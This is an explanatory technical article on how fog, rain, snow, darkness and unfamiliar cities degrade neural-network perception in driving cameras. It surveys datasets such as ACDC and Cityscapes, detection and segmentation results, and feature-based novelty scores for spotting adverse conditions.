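# Detecting adverse weather, night and unfamiliar cities in driving perception

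## What changes in the camera image, and what should a monitor notice?

A camera-based driving system uses a neural network to find the road, vehicles and people in each image. The network learns to do this from hand-labelled images, and its training conditions are the weather, light, places and cameras those images cover. Most networks are trained mainly on clear days. The network makes more mistakes in fog, rain, snow or darkness, or in a city absent from the training images, and there are no correct labels to reveal those mistakes while the car is driving. Engineers can therefore add a monitor, a component that uses novelty or uncertainty scores to trigger a warning or another action, such as slowing the car. A novelty score measures how much a new image differs from the training images. An uncertainty score is computed from the network's own outputs and measures how uncertain they are.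 Research on such scores is usually called out-of-distribution detection.

Suppose a car is waiting at the end of a street, with a van 20 metres ahead, a pedestrian in a dark coat crossing at 50 metres and a traffic light at 100 metres. On a clear day all three have sharp outlines and their usual colours. In fog the van looks almost normal, the pedestrian is a pale grey shape and the traffic light is barely visible. At night the traffic light is among the brightest things in the picture, while the pedestrian may be no brighter than the road behind. The pixels differ across these conditions, but the objects and their correct labels stay the same.

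### How weather, darkness and a new city alter the picture

Fog has the simplest physics. Sakaridis, Dai and Van Gool (2017), in *Semantic Foggy Scene Understanding with Synthetic Data*, use the standard optical model of daytime fog, in which every pixel is a mixture of light from the scene and light from the fog:

I(x) = R(x) · t(x) + L · (1 − t(x)), with t(x) = exp(−β · ℓ(x))

Here I(x) is what the camera records at pixel x, R(x) is what it would record in clear air, and L is the brightness of the fog itself. The transmission t(x) is the share of the scene's light that gets through the fog. It falls exponentially with the distance ℓ(x), and it falls faster in thicker fog, which has a larger β.

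Fog reduces the contrast between two surfaces at the same distance to a fraction t of its original value, because subtracting one pixel from the other cancels the fog's own light. With β = 0.02 per metre, t is about 0.67 at 20 metres (the van), 0.37 at 50 metres and 0.14 at 100 metres (the traffic light). Meteorological visibility is the greatest distance at which t is still at least 5%, which is 2.996/β, or 150 metres here. Fog is defined as visibility below one kilometre. The model assumes fog of even thickness and a single value of L for the whole picture. The second assumption generally holds only by day, because lamps light night fog unevenly.

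In the dark, a camera collects fewer photons, and random variation in their number makes the image grainy. A pixel that collects N photons on average fluctuates by about √N, which is 1% of the signal at 10,000 photons and 10% at 100. The camera can keep its shutter open longer, which blurs anything that moves, or amplify the signal, which amplifies the grain too. Headlamps also drive some pixels to their maximum value, and their light scatters inside the lens, causing glare that can hide a cyclist beside the car.

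A change in light does not always reduce accuracy. Cordts, Enzweiler and colleagues (2016), in *The Cityscapes Dataset for Semantic Urban Scene Understanding*, found that a network scored 3.8 percentage points higher on images from the end of the year than on their whole test set. They suspected that the soft light of cloudy autumn days was the reason. To check, they sorted the images by outside temperature, and accuracy was 4.5 points higher in cold weather and 0.9 points lower in warm, sunny weather. Strong sun casts hard shadows, which can also cause errors.

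Rain changes the image mainly through reflections. Dry asphalt scatters light in all directions, but a film of water reflects it more like a mirror, so the road shows upside-down cars and long streaks from lamps, and the glare can hide lane markings. Drops on the lens, or on the windshield in front of it, bend the light and smear the scene behind them. In snow, the road, kerb and pavement can merge into one white surface with no visible markings. Falling flakes add bright specks, but a street can also be snowy under a clear sky.

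An unfamiliar city changes what appears in the image but doesn't affect the camera's optics. Varma, Subramanian and colleagues (2018), in *IDD*, list differences between Indian streets and the mostly German streets of the Cityscapes dataset. Indian roads often have muddy edges that a car could partly drive on, while German roads usually have a pavement or a barrier. In India, cars show more wear, motorbikes often carry several people, and billboards are common. A network trained on Cityscapes tended to label the flat ground beside the road as road, whether or not it was safe to drive on. Much smaller cultural differences can matter too. Yu, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *BDD100K*, show that a network trained on German streets failed to recognise American traffic signs.

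The camera set-up usually changes along with the city. Lenses, mounting heights and colour processing vary between research cars. Varma and colleagues point out that the BDD100K images come from dashboard cameras inside the car, so many contain reflections from the glass. A score may therefore rise in a new city because of the camera rather than the streets.

### Domain shift, unknown objects and the design domain

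All these cases are examples of domain shift, in which the kind of images a network receives changes while its task and object classes stay the same. Papers often call this covariate shift. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) defines covariate shift as a change in p(x), the probability of meeting an input x, while p(y|x), the probability of a label y given that input, stays constant. Its example is a vision model trained on daytime images that then has to work at night. Another example is a camera that starts to blur its pictures.

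Darkness fits the strict definition only loosely, because the same pixels can have a different likely label at night. A nearly black patch in a daytime image is probably a tyre or a deep shadow, but in a night image it might be a wall, the road or a person. "Domain shift" is the safer term because it requires only that the task and the classes stay the same.

Unknown object classes are a separate problem. If a network has no class for auto-rickshaws, the three-wheeled taxis common in India, it must label each one as something else, however clear the picture. The error is then confined to one region of the image, whereas fog or darkness affects most of the scene. A network moved from Germany to India faces both unknown classes and changes across most of the scene. When Varma and colleagues compare networks across four datasets, they deal with this by counting only the 16 classes that all four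 share.

The vehicle's design sets a further boundary, independent of the training images. The operational design domain is the set of conditions in which a driving system is designed to work, such as road type, weather and time of day. ASAM's *OpenODD*, a draft standard from an association of carmakers and suppliers, takes its definition from the industry standard SAE J3016 and gives the example of a system limited to four-lane divided motorways in dry conditions. When rain begins, a car with that system has left its design domain, even if its perception still works perfectly. ASAM also warns against confusing the design domain with the operational domain, its term for the actual conditions on the road.

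The design domain and the training conditions seldom match exactly. Hodge and colleagues illustrate this with a traffic-sign detector for the European market. A Chinese sign lies outside its design domain. A rare European sign lies inside, but the training set may hold too few examples for the network to learn it. The network may also fail to learn a sign with plenty of examples because of how its developers set up the training. Novelty scores have trouble catching this last case because they compare the sign with the training images, which it resembles.

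### Unusual, unsure or wrong

Hodge and colleagues give out-of-distribution detection three objectives: to identify anomalous inputs, uncertainty in the model, and unsafe outputs. For perception these become three questions about an image. Is it unusual compared with the training images? Is the network unsure of its output? Is the output wrong? ("Unsafe" is narrower than "wrong", since a network that mistakes a strip of sky for a building has made an error that will rarely hurt anyone.)

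Unusual images, wrong outputs and low network confidence often occur together, but not always. On a bright, snowy morning, the image may look nothing like the training set while the network labels the road and every car correctly. At night, the network may label a pedestrian's pixels as road with 99% confidence. Networks also make mistakes on ordinary clear days, for instance on a thin pole far away. Confidence can also be low where the labels are correct, as often happens along the outlines of objects, where neighbouring pixels belong to different classes.

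In practice, the questions differ in the information they need. A computer in the car can compare a new image with the training images and read the network's confidence, but it can't check the output against correct labels, because it has none. A monitor therefore has to estimate the answer to the last question from something it can measure. The value of a novelty or uncertainty score depends largely on how well it tracks perception error, meaning the disagreement between the network's output and the correct labels.

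A score that recognises only the conditions has one legitimate use, which is to detect when the car has left its design domain. If a car isn't designed to drive in snow, it should act on a reliable snow detector even if its perception is still working. The detector is much less useful in a car that is designed for snow, because that car will drive through a lot of it and needs a monitor that detects on which stretches its perception has failed.

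### The datasets

Researchers test whether a score follows error by running the network on images that people have already labelled. Six datasets supply most of these images. Cityscapes is the usual source of training conditions. Cordts and colleagues recorded it in spring, summer and autumn, and deliberately avoided heavy rain and snow because they considered that such weather needs specialised methods and datasets. KITTI is older and narrower. *Vision meets Robotics* describes how Geiger, Lenz and colleagues recorded it around Karlsruhe with cameras and a laser scanner, in daytime on five days in autumn 2011, and left night, fog and rain for future work. KITTI's detection benchmark has 7,481 training and 7,518 test images, according to cvlibs' *Object Detection Evaluation*, and its segmentation benchmark has 200 of each.

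Sakaridis, Dai and Van Gool (2021) created *ACDC*, the main dataset for bad weather and night. They recorded streets in Switzerland in fog, at night, in rain and in snow. They then drove the same routes in clear daylight and used satellite positioning to pair each adverse image with a normal view of the same place.

| Dataset | Labelled images | Place | Conditions | Labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
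| Cityscapes | 5,000 in fine detail, 20,000 coarsely | 50 cities, mostly in Germany | Daytime, no heavy rain or snow | Pixels; 19 classes in evaluation |
| KITTI | 14,999 for detection, 400 for segmentation | Karlsruhe | Daytime | Boxes; pixels |
| BDD100K | 100,000 for detection, 10,000 for segmentation | United States | Day and night, varied weather | Boxes; pixels; weather and time tags |
| ACDC | 4,006: 1,000 fog, 1,006 night, 1,000 rain, 1,000 snow | Switzerland | One adverse condition per image, plus a matching normal view | Pixels; the 19 Cityscapes classes |
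| IDD | 10,004 | Hyderabad, Bangalore and their outskirts | Midday, dawn and dusk; some fog, dust and smog | Pixels; 34 classes |
| Foggy Cityscapes | The Cityscapes images with artificial fog | As Cityscapes | Visibility of 600, 300 or 150 metres | Taken over from Cityscapes |

A later version of ACDC adds labels that separate individual objects. It also labels 1,503 of the normal views, bringing the total to 5,509 labelled images. The labelled normal views allow a direct comparison of error in the same place with and without the bad weather.

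ACDC also has an unusual way of handling regions that are hard to read. Annotators first labelled only what they could identify with certainty in the adverse image. They then used the normal view and the surrounding video to fill in or correct labels, and marked every pixel whose label changed. These marks show which of a network's errors fall on pixels that annotators could not label reliably from the adverse image alone.

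Sakaridis and colleagues kept only the stretches of ACDC that showed a single, intense condition, so the dataset has no drizzle and no rainy nights. This makes it an easier test than real roads, where weather comes on gradually. The team also mounted the camera outside the windshield at night and in normal conditions, but behind it in fog, rain and snow. A score that separates rainy images from their normal counterparts might therefore be responding partly to the glass.

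BDD100K is far larger, and tens of thousands of drivers, rather than researchers, recorded it. They uploaded 40-second videos, and annotators labelled one frame from each. Yu and colleagues describe day and night videos as roughly equal in number. In the ACDC paper, Sakaridis and colleagues report that night images make up 40% of those labelled for detection but only about 3% (345 images) of those with pixel labels. They also consider the pixel labels for adverse conditions unreliable, because annotators treated those images exactly like clear ones. BDD100K is thus good for testing object detection at night but poor for testing segmentation. Its weather and scene categories are also blurred enough that a network Yu and colleagues trained to predict them reached an average accuracy of only about 50 to 60%.

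Foggy Cityscapes adds artificial fog to clear images, which sacrifices realism but allows a controlled comparison. The fog formula needs the distance of every pixel, so Sakaridis and colleagues estimated distances from the paired cameras of Cityscapes, filled the many gaps, and computed the fog. The dataset's page (Sakaridis, Dai and Van Gool, 2018) offers 5,000 images at three densities, the thickest with β = 0.02, as in the street example above, and 20,000 more at the middle density. They vouch for the quality of the fog in only 550 of the images. The street, traffic and camera are identical in the clear and foggy versions, so any difference in score comes from the artificial fog, including whatever is unrealistic about it.

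Some newer datasets pair labelled camera images of difficult conditions with data from other sensors. IDD-AW, from IIIT Hyderabad, has 5,000 labelled images of rain, fog, low light and snow on unstructured roads, each paired with a near-infrared image. MUSES has 2,500 labelled images in varied weather and light, with lidar, radar and other sensor recordings.

### The metrics

Semantic segmentation assigns a class, such as road or pedestrian, to every pixel. The standard measure is based on each class's intersection over union, TP/(TP + FP + FN), where TP is the number of pixels correctly given the class, FP the number wrongly given it and FN the number missed. If a network correctly labels 80 pedestrian pixels, misses 10 and wrongly adds 10, the result is 80/100 = 0.8. The mean over all classes is called the mIoU. If road scores 0.9, pedestrian 0.8 and pole 0.4, the mIoU is 0.7. Cordts and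 colleagues count pixels over the whole test set and warn that the measure is biased toward objects that fill a large part of the image. A distant child covers few pixels, so missing that child barely lowers the score.

An object detector draws boxes, and a box counts as correct when it overlaps a labelled box by more than a set amount. To score the detector, we rank its boxes by confidence and go down the list, calculating at each step the precision (the share of boxes so far that are correct) and the recall (the share of real objects found). Average precision summarises the resulting curve, and mAP is the mean of average precision over classes. Suppose there are two cars, and the ranked boxes are correct, wrong, correct. Precision is 1 when the first car is found and 2/3 when the second is found, so the average precision for cars is 0.83. If pedestrians are the only other class and score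 0.43, the mAP is 0.63.

The expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap between confidence and accuracy across groups of predictions with similar confidence, weighted by group size. If a model labels 100 pixels with 90% confidence and gets 70 right, and labels another 100 with 60% confidence and gets 60 right, the gaps are 0.2 and 0, so the ECE is 0.1.

AUROC is the probability that a random positive case gets a higher score than a random negative one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. If two foggy images (the positives) have novelty scores of 0.9 and 0.6, and two clear ones have 0.7 and 0.2, the foggy image scores higher in three of the four possible foggy-clear pairs, which gives an AUROC of 0.75. FPR95 is the share of shifted images wrongly accepted as normal when the threshold is set to accept 95% of normal images, so lower is better. If 30 of 100 foggy images fall below that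 threshold, the FPR95 is 30%.

An AUROC can only be interpreted if the reader knows which cases count as positive. In the foggy example, the positives were adverse images and the negatives were normal ones, so the 0.75 describes how well the score recognises fog. If the positives were instead the images on which the network made serious errors, the AUROC for the same four scores would describe how well the score finds mistakes. It could be much higher or lower, because some foggy images have few errors and some clear images have many. Papers report both measures as AUROC, but a high result for detecting adverse images is no evidence of a high result for detecting errors.

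## How much worse does perception get in fog, rain, snow and at night?

If a score follows perception error, it should rise most in the conditions where the network makes the most mistakes. *How Reliable Are Object Detection Models Beyond Clear Weather?* (Mahin, Das and colleagues, 2026) measured which conditions those are for object detection. Five detectors were trained on 12,424 clear daytime images from BDD100K and tested on 3,563 other clear images from the same dataset. They were also tested, without further training, on ACDC's images of fog, rain, snow and night.

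### Five detectors trained on clear days

Three of the detectors, YOLOv8n, YOLOv8m and YOLO11m, are YOLO models, which find all objects in a single pass over the image. Faster R-CNN first proposes regions that may hold an object and then classifies them. DETR uses a transformer, a type of network that relates every part of the image to every other part. Each detector had to find cars, buses, trucks and people, and a box counted as correct if its intersection over union with a labelled box exceeded 0.5. The mAP values below are percentages, and the last column gives the drop in mAP at night relative to the clear score.

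| Detector | Clear | Fog | Rain | Snow | Night | Drop at night |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv8n | 60.2 | 60.8 | 42.5 | 46.1 | 25.6 | 57.51% |
| YOLOv8m | 67.0 | 66.9 | 50.5 | 51.4 | 31.6 | 52.76% |
| YOLO11m | 68.2 | 68.8 | 51.7 | 51.6 | 31.7 | 53.58% |
| Faster R-CNN | 55.9 | 60.0 | 45.2 | 47.0 | 27.8 | 50.39% |
| DETR | 28.0 | 27.1 | 18.1 | 21.1 | 10.4 | 62.90% |

All five detectors did worst at night. Rain lowered their scores by 19% to 35% compared with clear conditions and snow by 16% to 24%, while fog had almost no effect. DETR had the largest percentage drop, 62.90% at night, partly because its clear score was so low. It lost 17.6 points and YOLO11m lost 36.5, but YOLO11m was still three times as accurate as DETR at night. All five detectors were trained for 100 passes through the data at the same learning rate. DETR's poor clear score suggests that this training setup didn't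 suit it, so the result may not hold for transformers in general.

Detection of buses and trucks worsened most. At night, average precision fell by 77 to 88% for buses and 73 to 91% for trucks, compared with 35 to 49% for people and 22 to 34% for cars. Scores for buses also fell by about half or more in rain and snow.

The three YOLO detectors had an expected calibration error (ECE) between 0.012 and 0.022 in every condition, and it was slightly lower in all four adverse conditions than in clear weather. Faster R-CNN's ECE rose from 0.20 in clear weather to between 0.24 and 0.28 in the adverse conditions, and was highest in rain. DETR's rose from 0.44 to between 0.53 and 0.58, and was highest at night.

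A YOLO detector can lose half its mAP and stay well calibrated because Mahin and colleagues computed ECE only over the boxes that a detector draws, so objects it misses don't count. YOLOv8m missed 68% of the people in the night images, and none of those misses affected its ECE. Detectors also tend to produce many boxes with very low confidence, nearly all of them wrong, which pull the average gap between confidence and accuracy towards zero if the calculation includes them. A low ECE is therefore useful evidence that the confidence of the reported boxes is about right, but not that the detector has found every object.

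### Weather, country and camera change together

Three of the five detectors did better in fog than in clear weather, Faster R-CNN by four points. Fog reduces contrast, so it is unlikely to have caused the improvement. The clear images come from BDD100K, which used dashboard cameras in the United States, and the foggy ones from ACDC, which used a different camera in Switzerland. The clear test images contain about 11 cars each, and the foggy ones about four. The foggy images also average about 0.5 people each, compared with 1.7 at night. Objects are usually easier to detect in sparse traffic, where fewer of them hide one another, and this may have offset the harm done by the fog.

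Some of the class results are based on very few objects. The fog images contain 23 buses, so each one missed lowers recall by more than four points. The night images contain 22 trucks, and each YOLO detector found five of them. Buses and trucks make up 79 of the 2,908 labelled objects at night, or under 3%, but they count for half of the mAP, which weights the four classes equally.

Averaged over only cars and people, the two classes with plenty of examples, the drop at night shrinks to between 27% and 39%, though night is still the worst condition. The drop is 13 to 19% in rain, 3 to 11% in fog and 1 to 5% in snow. All five detectors now do worse in fog than in snow, the reverse of the order in the full results.

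The rain result is also questionable because Mahin and colleagues list 1,661 rain images, but ACDC has only 1,000, so their rain set must contain duplicates or images of something else. The other three sets have between 487 and 496 images each. Mahin and colleagues also trained each detector once, with a fixed random seed, so differences of a point or two between detectors could be chance.

A clear-weather baseline from the same roads would separate the effect of snow from that of a new country and camera. Suppose a detector scores 68% on clear American images, 60% on clear Swiss images and 50% on snowy images of the same Swiss roads, taken with the same camera. The new country and camera then account for eight points of the drop, and snow accounts for the other ten.

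Sakaridis and colleagues provide such a baseline for segmentation networks trained on Cityscapes, using ACDC's labelled normal views. One of these networks, DeepLabv2, scored 65.1% mIoU on Cityscapes' validation images, 51.7% on ACDC's normal views and 38.0% on its adverse images. Of the 27.1-point total drop, 13.4 points appeared on the normal views. The researchers attribute this loss to the camera, since Swiss and German streets look alike, though new streets can also lower accuracy. The split is approximate because they tested on 500 normal images and 2,000 adverse ones.

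Another of their experiments is consistent with this. DeepLabv3+, a later version of the same network, scored 25.0% on ACDC's night images after training on Cityscapes, and 38.0% after training only on ACDC's snow images, none of which showed streets in the dark. Part of the gain may come from learning to handle poor visibility, but the snow images also came from the same camera and country as the night images.

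For detection, Sakaridis and colleagues trained Faster R-CNN on Cityscapes. Its mAP was 25.9% on the normal, clear-weather views, 23.9% in rain, 19.7% in fog and 14.4% at night. In snow it was 29.2%, higher than in clear weather. This may be because the snowy routes were easier, as the normal views come from all the routes.

In *Bridging Clear and Adverse Driving Conditions*, Shapiro, Showgan and Mullick (2025) at Bosch trained a detector on images of every condition in the ACDC dataset. It reached 53.0% average precision in fog but only 32.3% in clear weather, which they call an anomaly. A fair comparison therefore has to use the same route in fog and on a clear day, though the traffic and the camera's position relative to the windshield will still differ.

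Artificial fog avoids these difficulties. *LiDSeg* (Leta, Kyrkou and colleagues, 2026) compared segmentation networks on Cityscapes and Foggy Cityscapes. In the thickest fog, with 150 metres of visibility, standard networks lost between 12.7 and 21.7 points of mIoU. Dense fog evidently worsens perception even when nothing else changes, so the near-zero drop for the five detectors probably reflects the easy Swiss roads or thinner fog.

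### Segmentation on ACDC, in 2021 and now

Sakaridis and colleagues published ACDC in 2021. Of the networks they trained on its adverse images, HRNet did best, with 75.0% mIoU, compared with 80.4% on Cityscapes. When they trained HRNet only on Cityscapes, it scored 35.3% on ACDC overall and 20.6% at night. RefineNet trailed HRNet by almost ten points when both were trained on ACDC, but beat it by more than eight when both were trained only on Cityscapes. Training HRNet on both datasets gave 81.2% on Cityscapes and 74.8% on ACDC, so adding adverse images did not reduce its accuracy in good weather.

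Since then, the biggest gains have come from networks trained without adverse driving images. In *Spectral Invariant Fusion and Refinement for Domain Generalized Semantic Segmentation*, Bai, Zhuge and colleagues (2026) built SIFR on CLIP and DINOv2, two large networks that other groups had trained on huge, varied image collections. They kept both networks fixed and used Cityscapes to train only the parts that combine their outputs. SIFR reached 83.7% in fog and 57.9% at night, where the older networks in their comparison mostly scored between 13% and 34%. Although the driving data contained no adverse images, the collections used to train CLIP and DINOv2 may have included fog and darkness.

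Shapiro and colleagues used REIN, which adds small trainable modules to a large fixed network. They trained one version on Cityscapes and ACDC's normal views, and another on those images plus ACDC's adverse ones. Their results are especially useful because they include a clear-weather score from the same dataset. The table gives mIoU in percent.

| Network | Driving images used in training | Fog | Rain | Snow | Night | Clear ACDC |
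|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HRNet, Sakaridis and colleagues | Cityscapes | 38.4 | 44.8 | 35.1 | 20.6 | – |
| SIFR, Bai and colleagues | Cityscapes | 83.7 | 74.2 | 75.3 | 57.9 | – |
| REIN, Shapiro and colleagues | Cityscapes, clear ACDC | 83.5 | 78.7 | 77.0 | 57.8 | 78.6 |
| HRNet, Sakaridis and colleagues | Adverse ACDC | 74.7 | 77.7 | 76.3 | 65.3 | – |
| LiDSeg, Leta and colleagues | Foggy Cityscapes, adverse ACDC | 74.0 | 78.6 | 77.2 | 64.6 | – |
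| REIN, Shapiro and colleagues | Cityscapes, all of ACDC | 85.5 | 82.4 | 82.5 | 62.1 | 78.8 |

When REIN's training images came from the same country and camera as the test images but included no bad weather, it was as accurate in rain as in clear weather, 1.6 points worse in snow and 20.8 points worse at night. For a network like this, darkness is the only condition in ACDC that still causes a large average loss in accuracy.

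Training on images of adverse conditions raised REIN's score by 5.6 points in snow, 4.3 at night, 3.7 in rain and 2.1 in fog. Its night score was still 16.7 points below its clear-weather score, so unfamiliarity explains only a small part of its errors at night. The rest presumably come from information missing in dark images, which more night training images can't restore. With enough night images in the training set, a new night image would no longer get a high novelty score, but it would still be hard to segment.

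The rows of the table aren't strictly comparable, because REIN was tested on ACDC's validation images, and HRNet and LiDSeg on its test images, which seem to be easier at night. Leta and colleagues report 54.9 to 56.0% for their networks on the night validation images, against 64.6% on the test images. So REIN's 62.1% is probably a better result than HRNet's 65.3%.

LiDSeg scores 75.07% overall, almost the same as HRNet in 2021, with about 40 million parameters instead of 66 million. During training, an extra branch learns to reconstruct the clear image from the foggy one, which teaches the network features that are still present in fog. Sakaridis and colleagues later obtained 78.4% with a much larger network, ViT-Adapter, trained on ACDC's labelled adverse images.

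Networks that learn without those labels have caught up. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) reached 75.7% in *ICM* using labelled Cityscapes images and unlabelled adverse ones. Shapiro and colleagues reached 78.57% by training REIN on ACDC's clear images after converting them into artificial fog, rain, snow and night. The only real adverse images they used were a few unlabelled frames for matching colours.

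Some recent networks are less robust. In *FRIEREN* (2025), a network scored 81.86% mIoU on Cityscapes but 61.85% on ACDC. This 20-point drop again includes the effects of changing the camera and country.

### Which conditions do the most harm

Every detector and segmentation network described above performs worst at night, however it was trained. Leta and colleagues suggest that networks can learn to compensate for fog, rain and snow because these alter the red, green and blue channels of an image in much the same way, with a correlation above 0.8 between channels. At night the correlation is only about 0.5, because lamps light the scene unevenly and sensor noise varies with brightness. Dark images also contain little fine detail to recover.

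Fog, rain and snow have no consistent order of difficulty. Of the three, HRNet did worst in snow when trained on Cityscapes but in fog when trained on ACDC. SIFR did best in fog and worst in rain. All these results were measured on ACDC, so the roads alone can't explain the differences, which also depend on the network and its training.

The effect also depends on the task, because each condition affects different classes. Sakaridis and colleagues trained a separate DeepLabv3+ network for each condition. Road and pavement scored lowest in snow, which covers both. People, riders and bicycles scored lowest in fog, probably because distant ones are small and pale. At night, the score for sky fell to 84.2%, from around 98% by day, and scores for buildings, vegetation and traffic signs also fell. Li and colleagues describe similar confusions, and add that networks easily mistake wet pavement for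 road.

Snow harms segmentation more than detection, partly because a segmentation network has to find the edge of the pavement under the snow, whereas a detector only has to find the cars and people, which often stand out against white. A single warning threshold for snow would therefore suit one of the two tasks badly, even in the same car.

Error also varies within a condition, but these studies give one pooled score for each, which hides the spread between images. Comparing different samples gives some idea of that spread. Rain was the hardest of the three daytime conditions on ACDC's validation images, where LiDSeg networks scored 69 to 70%, but the easiest on the test images, where LiDSeg scored 78.6%. With only about 100 validation images per condition, a few difficult streets can shift the score by several points.

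Perception also gets worse as fog thickens. On Foggy Cityscapes, DDRNet, a fast network designed for use in vehicles and similar devices, scored 77.8% in clear air, 66.1% with 600 metres of visibility, 62.2% with 300 metres and 56.1% with 150 metres. The drop from its clear-air score nearly doubled between the lightest fog and the thickest. Mask2Former, a much larger network, scored 70.8% in the thickest fog, higher than DDRNet's score in the lightest. A monitor that detects fog but doesn't estimate its density would give the same warning at 600 metres of visibility as at 150, and the same warning for both networks.

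## Do novelty scores recognise bad weather and night?

Engineers can build a novelty score from the training images alone, without any examples of fog or darkness. Most novelty scores compare features, which are numbers that a neural network computes from an image. A few hundred features summarise what the image looks like. Comparing raw pixels would not work, because two clear images of the same street taken a metre apart differ in almost every pixel.

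### How the score works

Engineers first pass every training image through a feature extractor, a network with fixed weights that turns each image into a list of numbers called a feature vector. They then fit a model of how these vectors are distributed. In the car, the same extractor turns each new image into a vector, and the novelty score depends on how far this vector lies from the training vectors or how densely they surround it.

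Keser, Orhan and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Vision Foundation Models for Input Monitoring in Autonomous Driving*, compared five ways of modelling the distribution. The simplest is the mean cosine similarity between the new vector f and the n training vectors fᵢ:

c(f) = (1/n) · Σᵢ (f · fᵢ) / (|f| |fᵢ|)

Each term is the cosine of the angle between two vectors, so c(f) is 1 if f points in the same direction as every training vector. A faster version compares f only with the average training vector. If all the training vectors have the same length, the two versions differ only by a constant factor, so they rank images identically.

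A Gaussian mixture describes the training vectors as several overlapping clouds:

p(f) = Σₖ πₖ · N(f; μₖ, Cₖ)

Here N is the bell-shaped normal density, and cloud k has weight πₖ, centre μₖ and covariance matrix Cₖ, which gives its shape. The score is log p(f), which is low where training vectors are rare.

Suppose each vector has only two numbers. The training images form two equally large clusters, with narrow streets around (6, 2) and open roads around (2, 6), and each cluster has a variance of 1 in every direction. The average vector is then (4, 4). If a foggy image also has the vector (4, 4), in the gap between the clusters, its cosine similarity to the average is 1, the highest possible value. A narrow street at (6, 2) scores 0.89, so cosine similarity ranks the foggy image as more familiar. The mixture ranks them correctly, with a log p of −2.5 for the street and −5.8 for the foggy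 image.

A normalizing flow can follow more complicated shapes. It is a neural network that learns a reversible function g, which maps the training vectors onto a single standard normal distribution:

log p(f) = log N(g(f); 0, I) + log |det J(f)|

J is the matrix of derivatives of g, and its determinant corrects for the way g stretches or squeezes space around f. Keser and colleagues built g from layers that leave half of the numbers unchanged and use them to scale and shift the other half. In two dimensions, one such layer is

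y₁ = x₁ and y₂ = x₂ · exp(s(x₁)) + t(x₁)

where s and t are small neural networks. Suppose x₁ follows a standard normal distribution and the training vectors lie close to the curve x₂ = x₁², with a standard deviation of 0.1 around it. The layer can then learn y₂ = 10(x₂ − x₁²), which straightens the curve. An image on the curve at (1, 1) gets a log p of about 0, and one just below it at (1, 0.5) gets −12.5. A Gaussian mixture would need many small clouds to do the same.

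The remaining method, a one-class support vector machine, learns a boundary that encloses most of the training vectors. All five methods give higher values to familiar images, so the novelty score is the negative of this value.

### Results on fog, night, rain and snow

Keser and colleagues tested 19 feature extractors from four families of large vision models. CLIP learned to match 400 million images with their captions, while DINO and its successor DINOv2 learned from unlabelled images. Grounding DINO detects objects described in words, and the researchers used only its image-processing part, a Swin transformer.

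For artificial fog and rain, Keser and colleagues fitted each distribution model to the Cityscapes training images and treated the Cityscapes validation images as normal. The published paper implies that they did the same for ACDC, but in the appendix to their preprint they describe fitting the ACDC models to ACDC's own clear-weather training images and treating its clear-weather validation images as normal. That is a better test of whether a score recognises weather, because the normal and adverse images come from the same roads. The ACDC results are the same in the preprint and the published paper.

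The table gives the FPR95, the percentage of adverse images that the score classifies as normal. The artificial rain consists of drops on the lens. The researchers label their two fog densities 0.05 and 0.2, but they probably mean β = 0.005 and β = 0.02, the thinnest and thickest fog in Foggy Cityscapes.

| Feature extractor | Distribution model | Thin artificial fog | Thick artificial fog | Artificial rain | ACDC fog | ACDC night | ACDC rain | ACDC snow |
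|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grounding DINO, Swin-B | Normalizing flow | 36 | 0 | 0 | 8 | 2 | 35 | 4 |
| Grounding DINO, Swin-B | Gaussian mixture | 79 | 17 | 0 | 16 | 10 | 60 | 24 |
| Grounding DINO, Swin-B | Cosine to average | 84 | 38 | 2 | 58 | 13 | 62 | 58 |
| CLIP, RN50x64 | Normalizing flow | 67 | 21 | 4 | 4 | 23 | 22 | 3 |
| CLIP, RN50x64 | Gaussian mixture | 76 | 26 | 1 | 6 | 13 | 26 | 5 |
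| CLIP, RN50x64 | Cosine to average | 77 | 31 | 3 | 7 | 9 | 17 | 5 |
| DINO, ViT-B/8 | Normalizing flow | 52 | 9 | 0 | 35 | 27 | 58 | 34 |
| DINOv2, ViT-G/14 | Normalizing flow | 83 | 54 | 35 | 46 | 31 | 58 | 28 |

Keser and colleagues consider Grounding DINO with a normalizing flow the best combination. It accepted 2% of the night images, 4% of the snow images and 8% of the fog images, but 35% of the rain images. The 35% has a standard error of about five percentage points because there are so few validation images per condition. The published table shows only the two best extractors from each family, chosen by their FPR95 on the test images, so the figures are probably a little optimistic.

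On real weather, the cosine to the average CLIP vector, a much simpler method, did as well as Grounding DINO and its flow. Its mean FPR95 over the four ACDC conditions was 9.5%, compared with about 12%. The two extractors need different distribution models, since the cosine on Grounding DINO's features accepted more than half of the fog and snow images. CLIP was also faster, processing 31 images a second on a data-centre graphics card compared with 16 for Grounding DINO. Because weather rarely changes from one frame to the next, a car could compute either score for only a fraction of its images.

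DINOv2 did poorly, even though its training data included both Cityscapes and ACDC, according to Keser and colleagues. It is also one of the two networks behind SIFR, which segments foggy streets very accurately. Both results may occur because DINOv2's features hardly change in fog, which would help a network segment the street but leave a novelty score with little to measure.

A huge training collection isn't essential for recognising fog. With Gaussian mixtures fitted to the features of two ResNet-50 networks, the one trained on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, accepted 28% of the thick-fog images, and CLIP's version accepted 47%. Features learned from Cityscapes alone were much worse. The researchers trained autoencoders, which compress an image and then reconstruct it, and fitted the same five models to the compressed versions. These accepted at least 81% of the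 artificial-rain images. (An autoencoder's reconstruction error can also serve as a novelty score.)

Thin fog remains a problem for all the extractors. Even the best combination accepted 36% of the thin-fog images. If thin fog corresponds to 600 metres of visibility, DDRNet had already lost almost 12 points of mIoU at that density.

### Why wet streets are harder than drops on the lens

Grounding DINO with a flow recognised nearly all of the artificial rain but missed a third of ACDC's rain images. Keser and colleagues suggest that the features respond more to disturbances at the camera than to changes in the scene. The artificial rain puts drops on the lens that distort patches across the whole picture, whereas ACDC's rain images, according to the paper's appendix, show streets still wet after the rain.

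Fog, snow and darkness are also changes in the scene, yet the same score detected nearly all of them. How much of the image changes probably matters more. Fog and darkness affect almost every pixel, and snow covers the ground, roofs and trees. A wet road looks different from a dry one, but the buildings, trees and sky look much as they do on any overcast day, so a vector that summarises the whole image changes less.

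The ACDC camera was behind a windshield in fog, rain and snow, which could also raise the score. This effect is probably small, since the rain images were still the hardest to recognise. It can't explain the night result, because the camera was outside the glass at night.

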